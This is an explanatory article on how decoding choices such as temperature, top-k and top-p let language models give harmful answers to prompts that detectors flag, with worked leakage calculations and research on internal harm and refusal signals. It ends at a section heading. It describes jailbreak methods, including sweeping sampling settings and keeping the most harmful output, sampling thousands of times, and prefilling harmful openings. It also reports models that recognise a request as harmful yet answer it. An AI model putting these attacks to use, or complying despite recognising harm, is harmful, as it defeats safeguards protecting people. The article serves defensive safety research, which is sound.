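# Flagging a harmful prompt versus forcing a refusal: how random sampling lets unsafe text through, and which decoding defences prevent it

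## How does a language model choose its words, and where can a safety check act?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time. At each step it estimates how likely every possible next fragment is, and a procedure called decoding then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. Companies that run chat assistants train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run a separate detector, which is any classifier, probe or other test that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. Because the detector is separate from decoding, its label affects the answer only if someone builds the system to act on it, so a prompt labelled harmful can still get a harmful answer.

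### From a prompt to the next token

Suppose a user types "How do I get into a locked car?" Software first wraps the message in a chat template, which adds markers for the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. A tokenizer cuts the result into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. From that list the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

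$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. The decoder picks one token and adds it to the list, and the model computes new scores for the longer list. This loop runs until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the answer reaches a maximum length (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *SafeDecoding*).

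The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The ordinary generation loop never removes a token after sampling it, so an unlucky draw at the first position becomes part of the context for every later one.

Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $\exp((z_i - z_j)/T)$, so a token whose score is one point higher than another's is 2.72 times as probable at $T = 1$ and 1.65 times as probable at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability. As $T$ grows, the distribution flattens and unlikely tokens become more probable.

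### Greedy decoding and the sampling rules

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, traced the incoherence of text sampled from the entire vocabulary to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which are each improbable but together come up too often. Most decoders therefore truncate the vocabulary to a limited set of tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and draw from that set. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) calls it the "active set".

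The common rules differ only in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

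The table applies each rule to the first word of an answer to the locked-car question. The example uses invented scores and a vocabulary of only five tokens. The last four columns start from the probabilities at $T = 1$.

| First token | Logit | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | Greedy | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 4.0 | 62.4% | 41.7% | 100% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 63.1% |
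| You | 3.0 | 22.9% | 25.3% | – | 26.9% | 24.5% | 23.2% |
| I | 2.0 | 8.4% | 15.4% | – | – | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| Call | 1.5 | 5.1% | 12.0% | – | – | – | 5.2% |
| Sorry | 0.0 | 1.1% | 5.6% | – | – | – | – |

Top-p keeps "I" because "If" and "You" together have only 85.3% of the probability. Min-p keeps "Call" because its probability is above the cutoff, which is 5% of 62.4%, or about 3.1%. Samplers normally apply temperature before removing tokens. At $T = 2$, top-p with the same 0.9 threshold would keep four tokens instead of three, while top-k would still keep two.

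A fixed $k$ suits some positions in a sentence and not others. Holtzman and colleagues pointed out that a small $k$ makes the text bland where dozens of words would fit, while a large $k$ lets in bad candidates where only one or two would fit, and the rescaling then raises the bad candidates' chances. Top-p adapts to the shape of the distribution, though less well at high temperatures. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model gives "light" a 98.3% probability of being the next word in a sentence about rainbows. At $T = 3$ that falls to 34.4%, and top-p still admits "water" and even "a". Min-p keeps only two words, "light" (at 80.9%) and "sunlight".

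Always taking the top token, known as greedy decoding, would remove the randomness, but one reason developers avoid it is that the model can start repeating itself. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 model, search for highly probable text, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Developers of newer, far better models still warn about repetition. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the guide to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, advises against greedy decoding when the model reasons before answering, because it can lead to "endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* advises leaving the temperature at 1.0 and mentions looping as a risk of lowering it.

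The other reason to choose words at random is variety. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of refusals under random sampling, notes that fiction needs variety, and so do methods that draw several solutions to a problem and combine them.

Outside developers often cannot change a model's sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. A business that builds on these services therefore cannot switch to greedy decoding as a precaution, but the provider could, as could anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware.

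### What a trained refusal is

A language model generates a refusal in the same loop as any other text. Developers train the model to refuse partly through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and partly through reinforcement learning, in which answers that people prefer earn a higher reward. After this training, the model usually assigns high logits to tokens that begin a refusal when it receives a harmful prompt. The decoder doesn't enforce a refusal, however, so random sampling can still select a different token. How often this happens depends on the decoder's settings.

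Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, which opened 87 of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding with "I'm sorry, but I" when given harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

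Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its version from before safety training, token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They attribute this early difference to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin a harmful reply and then break off to refuse, so fine-tuning includes almost no such cases. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded on answers it wrote itself. Once nearly all of those start with a refusal, training hardly ever reaches a harmful continuation to penalise.

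That account fits the measurements, although both models are now old. It also fits some newer evidence. Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, with a program that looked for known refusal openings. Most of the refusals the program missed used wording that wasn't on its list. Only 4.3% of the missed refusals began by complying and declined later.

A refusal can be predicted even earlier, from the model's internal state. Howard and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the activations (the internal numbers) at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any of its answer. The classifier predicted whether the greedy answer would be a refusal with an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 on all seven models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1.0 would be perfect.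 An ordinary decoder chooses tokens one at a time from the logits, without using this prediction.

In models that reason before they answer, the first tokens generated are not the first tokens of the answer. Qwen3 in its thinking mode writes a block of reasoning first, and thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Howard and colleagues switched thinking off in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma models they tested, so their results on opening words apply to models that answer straight away.

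### Where a check can act

A safety check can first act before the model generates any text. A separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, can check the text of the prompt. Alternatively, a probe can check the target model's activations while that model processes the prompt, so the operator does not need to run a second model. Both methods evaluate only the prompt, because the model has not written a reply yet.

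A safety check can act next at the opening of the answer, where an operator can inspect the first few tokens, shift their probabilities, or write them directly. Trained refusals are concentrated in these tokens, so a small intervention may have a large effect.

A streaming classifier can score the partial answer as the model writes it and stop generation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* dates this feature to the Claude 4 models, and Claude Fable 5 runs classifiers both on the request and during generation. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can refuse before any output, leaving the answer empty, or partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text in the second case, but a streaming application may already have shown it to the user.

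A check on the finished answer has the most information to use, but it also causes the longest delay, because the operator must hold back the whole text until the check is complete.

Xu and colleagues sort defences into those that detect an attack and those that mitigate it. A detector's flag does not change the probabilities the model samples from, so if the operator only records the flag, sampling continues as before.

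### Two meanings of "prefill"

Engineers use "prefill" for two unrelated things that happen around the start of an answer. The first is the phase of computation in which the model processes the entire prompt, before it produces its first new token. During this phase, the model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. The activations that a prompt probe reads become available when this phase ends.

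In the second sense, prefill is text that someone places at the start of the assistant's answer for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this to users of older Claude models as a way to skip preambles or force a format such as JSON. A prefilled refusal is prefill in this sense, since the operator writes the first words of the refusal and the model freely generates the rest.

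Developers now have less access to prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's answer. Claude Fable 5 returns an error when a developer tries it, and Google requires developers who move to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models to remove prefilled model turns. These restrictions apply to customers and do not stop a provider from inserting words on its own servers.

### Recall, attack success and over-refusal

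Some measures describe the detector and others describe the answers, and the two are easy to confuse. The invented counts below are for a system whose detector screens 500 prompts.

| Prompts | Total | Flagged by detector | Refused in the answer | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 | 85 | 15 |
| Harmless | 400 | 20 | 12 | 388 |

The detector's recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 20 out of 400 or 5%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers, 15%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, 12 out of 400 or 3%.

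Published figures follow these definitions only loosely. Some studies use "recall" for the share of harmful prompts that the whole system refuses, which would be 85% in this example. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. They reported an "attack success rate" only for tests with a deliberate attack, and a "harmfulness rate" otherwise. Howard and colleagues took a majority vote of three classifier models and used a separate test to identify gibberish. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B at $T = 2$ with its default top-p of 0.9, that test marked 99.97% of the outputs as gibberish. A study that counted everything except a refusal as a successful attack would have reported a very high success rate for these outputs.

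The table also shows why a detector's recall does not measure how safe the answers are. The detector missed 10 harmful prompts, but the model answered 15, including at least five that the detector had flagged.

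## Why can a prompt that was flagged as harmful still get a harmful answer?

An operator's software can use a detector's flag to influence the answer in three ways. It can add text to the context, such as an extra instruction or the opening words of a refusal. It can change the token probabilities, for instance by raising the logits of refusal words. It can also change which steps the program runs next (the control flow), for instance by returning a fixed message without calling the model. A system that only records the flag is called detect-only.

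Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $f(x)$ for the flag. The sampling loop draws $y$ from $p(y \mid x)$. The detector computes the flag from the prompt alone, so in a detect-only system the answers follow the same distribution as with no detector:

$$p(y \mid x, f(x)) = p(y \mid x)$$

Flagged prompts may get harmful answers less often than harmful prompts that the detector misses, but the flag doesn't cause that difference. Bluntly worded requests are easier to detect and also more likely to trigger a trained refusal.

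*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) detects harmful prompts by measuring how likely a model is to begin its answer with each of several set phrases. It appends agreeing openings such as "Sure" and refusing ones such as "I'm sorry" to copies of the prompt, then averages the log-probabilities of each group. The harmfulness score is the refusing average minus the agreeing average, and it flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. The model still generates its ordinary answer from the original prompt, without the test phrases, so the score has no effect on the answer.

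### Calculating how much harm gets through

Leakage is harmful text that a model produces in answer to a flagged prompt. Its contribution to the total follows from splitting the harmful prompts into those the detector misses and those it flags:

$$H = (1-r)\,u + r\,L$$

$H$ is the share of all harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, and $r$ is the detector's recall. The harm rate is $u$ on missed prompts and $L$ on flagged ones, so $rL$ is the leakage as a share of all harmful prompts.

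The table shows this calculation for 1,000 harmful prompts with $r = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, all illustrative values. A hard block answers every flagged prompt with a fixed message, and the model writes nothing.

| Arrangement | $L$ | Harmful answers to 100 missed prompts | Harmful answers to 900 flagged prompts | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect-only | 0.08 | 30 | 72 | 10.2% |
| Prefilled refusal that sometimes fails | 0.01 | 30 | 9 | 3.9% |
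| Hard block | 0 | 30 | 0 | 3.0% |

Every row uses the same detector. How much harmful text gets through depends on what the operator has the system do when the detector flags a prompt. A hard block always refuses flagged prompts, so none of them gets a harmful answer.

Better detection cannot make a detect-only system safer. The 10.2% in the top row is the model's harm rate with no detector. A detector with 99% recall would flag more of the prompts that led to the 102 harmful answers, but the model would still give those answers.

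Recall also overstates what a hard block achieves in this example. The block catches 90% of harmful prompts but prevents only 72 of the 102 harmful answers, or 71%, because missed prompts get harmful answers more often than caught ones would. The other 30 harmful answers all come from missed prompts. Raising recall to 95% would halve the rate of harmful answers to 1.5% if $u$ stayed at 0.3, though $u$ could rise if the prompts that still got through were the best disguised.

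The formula gives the rate of harmful answers per prompt, but a determined user can send many prompts. At 3% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 46% of the time, even with the hard block. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from what fails, but an attacker who keeps trying can still have a high chance of success when the rate per prompt is low.

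Published designs often block flagged prompts outright. *Bridging the Safety Gap* (2025) recommends rejecting every query that its classifier labels unsafe, whatever the type of risk. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pattern filter, a small classifier and a larger model arranged in sequence, each of which can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on. SelfDefend, which Yang and colleagues compared with their own system, generates an answer and checks the prompt's safety in parallel. If it classifies the prompt as harmful, it shows the user a safety message instead of the answer.

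*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) provides data for calculating a real leakage rate. The three Microsoft researchers collected answers from gpt-4 and gpt-5.1 to 1,250 prompts, with content filtering switched off. Trained annotators wrote the prompts, then rated every prompt and every answer separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If these ratings stand in for a detector that never misses, $L$ is 12.8%, because 109 of the roughly 850 prompts rated harmful got a harmful answer. Of those answers, 66 were of low severity, 36 medium and seven high.

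A hard block on those prompts would have prevented 109 of the 141 harmful answers in the study, including all seven of high severity. The other 32 were replies to prompts rated safe, which a correctly working prompt filter would have let through. The block would also have withheld more than 700 answers that annotators rated safe, some of them refusals and some presumably useful. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so the 12.8% does not estimate how often leakage happens in ordinary traffic.

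### When a detect-only system makes sense

Detect-only makes sense when an operator wants information and does not rely on the detector for protection. A company can log a new detector's flags on live traffic and count the false alarms before letting it block answers. The logs also help with account review, because 20 variations on a suspicious prompt from the same person are usually stronger evidence of misuse than a single prompt.

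Researchers also need to flag prompts without blocking them. To measure how often a model answers prompts that a detector would catch, they have to let the model respond, since a hard block would make $L$ zero however the model behaves.

### Models that label a request harmful and then answer it

The same model can both detect harmful prompts and answer them. Several teams have asked a model whether a prompt is harmful, then given it the same prompt as an ordinary request. The second run does not include the label from the first, so the two runs together form a detect-only system.

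In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on WildJailbreak, a dataset in which about half the instructions contain a jailbreak, meaning a trick intended to get past refusal training. When told to output 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one, Mistral flagged 84% of the unsafe test prompts. Llama Guard, a classifier built for this purpose, flagged 56%. Yet when Mistral answered the test prompts instead of labelling them, about half of its answers were unsafe.

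If the two percentages cover the same prompts, Mistral must have both labelled as unsafe and answered unsafely at least 34% of them, since 84% and 50% add up to 134%. The leakage $L$ is therefore at least 34/84, or about 40%.

However, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction-following version of Mistral as lacking explicit alignment training, so one would not expect it to refuse reliably. The check for false alarms was also easy, because it used exam questions, which look nothing like harmful requests. Mistral correctly did not flag 98% of them, but this does not show how well it would separate a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

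Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found larger gaps between flagging and refusing in models that usually refuse plainly worded requests. Without a jailbreak, harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at most 9% of the time on two standard test sets. The team then gave Qwen 500 prompts made with one jailbreak method. Qwen labelled 84% of them harmful when asked, but withstood only 8% when it had to answer. With a different method, Llama labelled every prompt harmful but withstood only 34%. Ding and colleagues chose these examples to motivate their own defence, so the gaps are probably towards the high end.

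Their defence uses the label by placing an instruction before each prompt to check for harm and refuse if there is any. Average attack success fell from 67% to 1% on Qwen and from 57% to 1% on Llama, so the same models were evidently able to refuse most of these prompts.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on harmful prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, which they use to test general content safety rather than resistance to jailbreaks. They asked each model whether the prompt was unsafe, had the same model answer it with no added safety instructions, and then used an automated grader to judge the answer. For Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B, about 5% of all the harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though the model had labelled them harmful. This figure is $rL$, which counts unflagged prompts in the total, so the rate among flagged prompts is somewhat higher.

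The next table puts these results in the terms of the formula. The ranges are the limits that the published percentages allow.

| Study | Model | Harmful prompts | $r$ | $rL$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks, one method | 84% | 76–84% | 90–100% |
| Ding and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks, another method | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Mixed, many jailbreaks | 84% | 34–50% | 40–60% |
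| Hu and colleagues | gpt-4, gpt-5.1 | Written by annotators | 100% (human labels) | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-8B | General moderation set | Not given | About 5% | At least 5% |

The highest rates all come from tests with jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are designed to defeat refusals, and they apparently do less to impair a model's ability to label the request. The models and how answers were judged also differ between tests, so the table cannot show how much of the spread comes from jailbreaks alone.

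The lowest figure depends on a language model's judgement of which answers are harmful, and such judgements can be unreliable. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade answers, only 23% of its "harmful" labels matched the annotators', and it caught 48% of the answers they had marked harmful. For prompts, those figures were 82% and 92%. A leakage rate of 5% could therefore be much too high or much too low.

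### Separate internal signals for harm and refusal

Asking a model whether a prompt is harmful adds a question to its input, so a correct reply does not prove that the model also computes whether the prompt is harmful when processing it as an ordinary request. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to test that.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the chat template that follows it. At each position they located a cluster of harmful prompts that the model refused and a cluster of harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the template. Harmless prompts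 that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

Closeness between clusters is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. They calculated a "harmfulness direction", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction, and a corresponding "refusal direction". Adding either one to the activations for a harmless prompt made the model refuse it. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction to a plainly harmful prompt changed a correct "Certainly" to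 "No". The refusal direction seems to have made the model produce refusal-like words even when they were the wrong answer.

The harmfulness signal is strong enough to work as a detector. A classifier built on it caught 75% of the persuasive jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. For three-quarters of these prompts, then, Qwen2 gave an answer even though its activations contained usable evidence of harm.

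*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five model families, though only at certain depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide in the middle layers and become almost unrelated in the late ones. Jailbreaks also differed in which signal they suppressed. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Reworded requests did the opposite, and requests hidden in computer code suppressed both. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal from the prompt would catch the persona prompts but could miss the other two kinds.

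Over the first 32 tokens of the answer, both signals became strong for the persona and reworded prompts, and moderately strong for the code prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the course of the answer. But they studied only successful jailbreaks, so their data cannot show how often a late signal stops a harmful answer. When they fine-tuned models to activate both signals together, average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B. The training also included examples of refusals, which probably account for some of the improvement.

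Orgad and colleagues scored each of a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) by how much it contributed to harmful answers. They excluded parameters that ordinary tasks rely on and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters but sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The altered models could still classify harmful requests, explain their dangers and refuse them, although they refused so readily that the team had to write the start of the answer to get them to classify or explain anything. Removing the parameters behind refusal left the ability to generate harmful text intact. Writing harmful text and judging it therefore seem to depend on largely different parts of the model, which would explain how a model can recognise a prompt as harmful and still give a harmful answer.

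Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, traced both signals through individual requests. They gave Gemma-3-27B 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless clinical questions. A second model, trained to translate activations into plain language, described Gemma's internal state at every token. A third model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

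Gemma refused 14 of the 20 unsafe requests and answered six. While it processed the requests, safety concerns appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 it refused and all six it answered, but for none of the harmless questions. Once the answer began, explicit refusal appeared in all 14 refused cases and in none of the six others. If a safety concern counts as a flag, recall was 17 out of 20, and $L$, the share of flagged requests that Gemma answered, was six out of 17, or 35%. That rate is very uncertain because there were so few requests, and the translating model may sometimes describe its own knowledge of a topic instead of what Gemma computed.

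Hauke and colleagues suggest that the model commits to a refusal only when it starts to write. However, Howard and colleagues trained a probe that predicted greedy refusals almost perfectly from the last token of the prompt, which suggests an earlier commitment. The two findings are compatible if the model already holds the information at the end of the prompt but the plain-language descriptions are too coarse to show it.

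Gemma's answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause any of the six harmful ones. Lowering the temperature would not have prevented them.

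## How do temperature, top-k and top-p turn a likely refusal into an answer?

Random sampling creates a separate risk for prompts that the model would refuse under greedy decoding. The most probable first token begins a refusal, but sampling can select a different token, with a probability that depends on the decoding settings. If that token begins to comply, whether harmful text follows depends on what the model does next.

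### A two-token example

Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens in reply to a harmful prompt. "Sorry" starts a refusal, "Sure" starts a compliant answer, and the logit for "Sorry" is 4 points higher. The softmax formula then gives "Sure" a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4/T}}$$

and the chance that at least one of $n$ independent answers starts with "Sure" is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
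|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "Sure" in one answer | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Chance of at least one "Sure" in ten answers | 0.3% | 17% | 72% |
| Answers needed for an even chance of one "Sure" | 2,067 | 39 | 6 |
| Chance in one answer with top-p = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 11.9% |
| Chance in one answer with top-k = 2 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

The last two rows apply truncation after temperature. At $T = 1$, "Sorry" has 98.2% of the probability. That exceeds 95%, so top-p removes "Sure", and no number of attempts will produce it. At $T = 2$, "Sorry" has only 88.1%, so top-p keeps both tokens. As the temperature rises past about 1.36, the chance of "Sure" jumps from zero to 5%.

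With top-k = 2, "Sure" remains a candidate at every temperature, though it may still be very unlikely. At $T = 0.5$, the decoder would pick it about once in 3,000 answers.

Top-k is not always the riskier rule, though. If "Sure" is replaced with 100 tokens that don't begin a refusal, each scoring 8 points below "Sorry", they together have 3.2% of the probability at $T = 1$, and top-p removes them all. At $T = 2$ they have 65%. Top-p then keeps 93 of them, and the decoder draws one of those 63% of the time. Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps only one, which the decoder draws 1.8% of the time. Real vocabularies have a long tail of such tokens, so the top two scores alone don't determine the risk.

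A refusal also takes more than one token. If sampling has an independent 1.8% chance of leaving the refusal at each of the first three tokens, the total chance is 5.3%.

### Why an early token matters, and why it is not enough

Once "Sure" is in the context, the model predicts what follows "Sure", not what would have followed "Sorry". Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which safety training has made the first token of a harmful answer almost impossible, but has left the rest of the answer certain once that token appears. Such a model would look safe in ordinary tests, but sampling that first token just once would produce the whole answer.

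Real models fall short of that extreme. Qi and colleagues wrote the opening tokens of a harmful answer for Llama-2-7B-Chat and let the model continue. With five tokens written for it, 42% of the completed answers were harmful. Even with 40, only 57% were.

If 42% of complying starts lead to harm, multiplying the probabilities of the two steps in the example gives a harm rate of roughly 0.8% at $T = 1$ and 5% at $T = 2$. Both figures are probably too high, because a start as weak as "Sure" commits the model much less firmly than five tokens of an actual harmful answer. Temperature also affects every later token, and the extra randomness can lead the model back to a refusal or make the text too garbled to be useful.

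In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that answers varied more at higher temperatures, but compliance did not increase. Four open models each answered 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The share of requests whose label changed between the five runs rose from 7.8% at $T = 0$ to 19.4% at $T = 1$, but full compliance was lowest at $T = 1$, at 3.0% of answers.

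Larsen suggests that the answers at $T = 1$ may have been less coherent, which is plausible because the decoder sampled from the entire vocabulary, without top-k or top-p. Another likely reason is that random sampling also produces refusals to requests that the model would answer under greedy decoding. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category and had the highest compliance rate, 45.9%, so sampling could turn many answers into refusals.

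The 7.8% at $T = 0$ can arise even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and the tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 17.6%. The labelling model also added some noise, because it sometimes gave identical answers different labels.

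### The first demonstration

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) first showed that changing the decoding settings could be enough to defeat refusal training in open models. Their paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, describes an attack that does not change the wording of the harmful request. The attacker removes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and generates answers at 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0, 20 values of top-p over the same range, and nine values of top-k from 1 to 500. A scoring program picks the answer it rates most harmful, and the attack succeeds if that answer is harmful.

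Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It succeeded on 84.3% of the requests in the original study's test set and on 54.9% of their own 330 harmful instructions. Without an attack, the model gave harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests in their tests.

The number of attempts probably explains much of the attack's result. Extreme randomness cannot explain it, because no temperature was above 1.0. Varying one setting at a time would produce 49 answers per request. If every answer had the same independent 3.7% chance of being harmful, the attack would succeed on 84.3% of requests. Real requests differ in risk, so 3.7% is not an estimate of the true rate, but the example shows how much higher the success rate over 49 attempts can be than the risk of asking once.

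Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that start to comply and then break off into a refusal. With five harmful tokens prefilled, the harm rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The decoding attack's success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on the original test set and from 54.9% to 11.3% on the other. This supports the idea that random draws do so much damage because models rarely recover from a bad start. But it isn't a clean test, because about half of the safety training examples were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, and those could also have made the model more likely to begin with a refusal.

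Models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023, still lose refusals when the temperature rises. Howard and colleagues found that seven open models kept an average of 91.9% of their greedy refusals at $T = 2$. Models that reason before answering are affected too. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) presents a training method for such models and tests it under different sampling settings. Higher temperature, top-p and top-k all tended to raise attack success. Temperature had the largest effect, and attack success on the WildJailbreak prompts rose sharply above 0.8.

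### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An attacker does not need to vary the settings. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers at $T = 1$ to each of 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers | Difference (points) |
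|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 62.3 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 26.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 17.6 |

With this many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If the automated judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even for a model that never produced a harmful one. The judge cannot have made errors that often on Olmo's answers, because it flagged an answer for only 17.9% of requests. Its error rate on the other models' answers could be higher, so their figures are less certain.

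The table also shows why the repeated-sampling formula needs a probability for each request rather than an average. If every request has a 1.8% chance of a harmful answer, the average harm rate is 1.8% and ten attempts would succeed on 17% of requests. The average would be the same if the model always answered 1.8% of requests and never answered the rest, but ten attempts would then still succeed on only 1.8%. Real test sets fall between these extremes. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. Within that group, the median expected number of attempts needed was only two, so much of the risk came from a small set of requests.

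Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut based on importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample from that version, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability for answer $y_i$, $q$ is the unsafe version's, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of an answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In one variant, the unsafe version writes only the opening tokens and the original model writes the rest. This works because the opening strongly affects the rest of the answer.

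Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording of a request could change its harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Testing one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users make the same request in different words. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by extrapolating from a sample of requests to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. In a test that drew at least 100 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest probabilities often followed a roughly straight line on the study's plots, as the forecast requires.

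### Which answers can the decoder reach?

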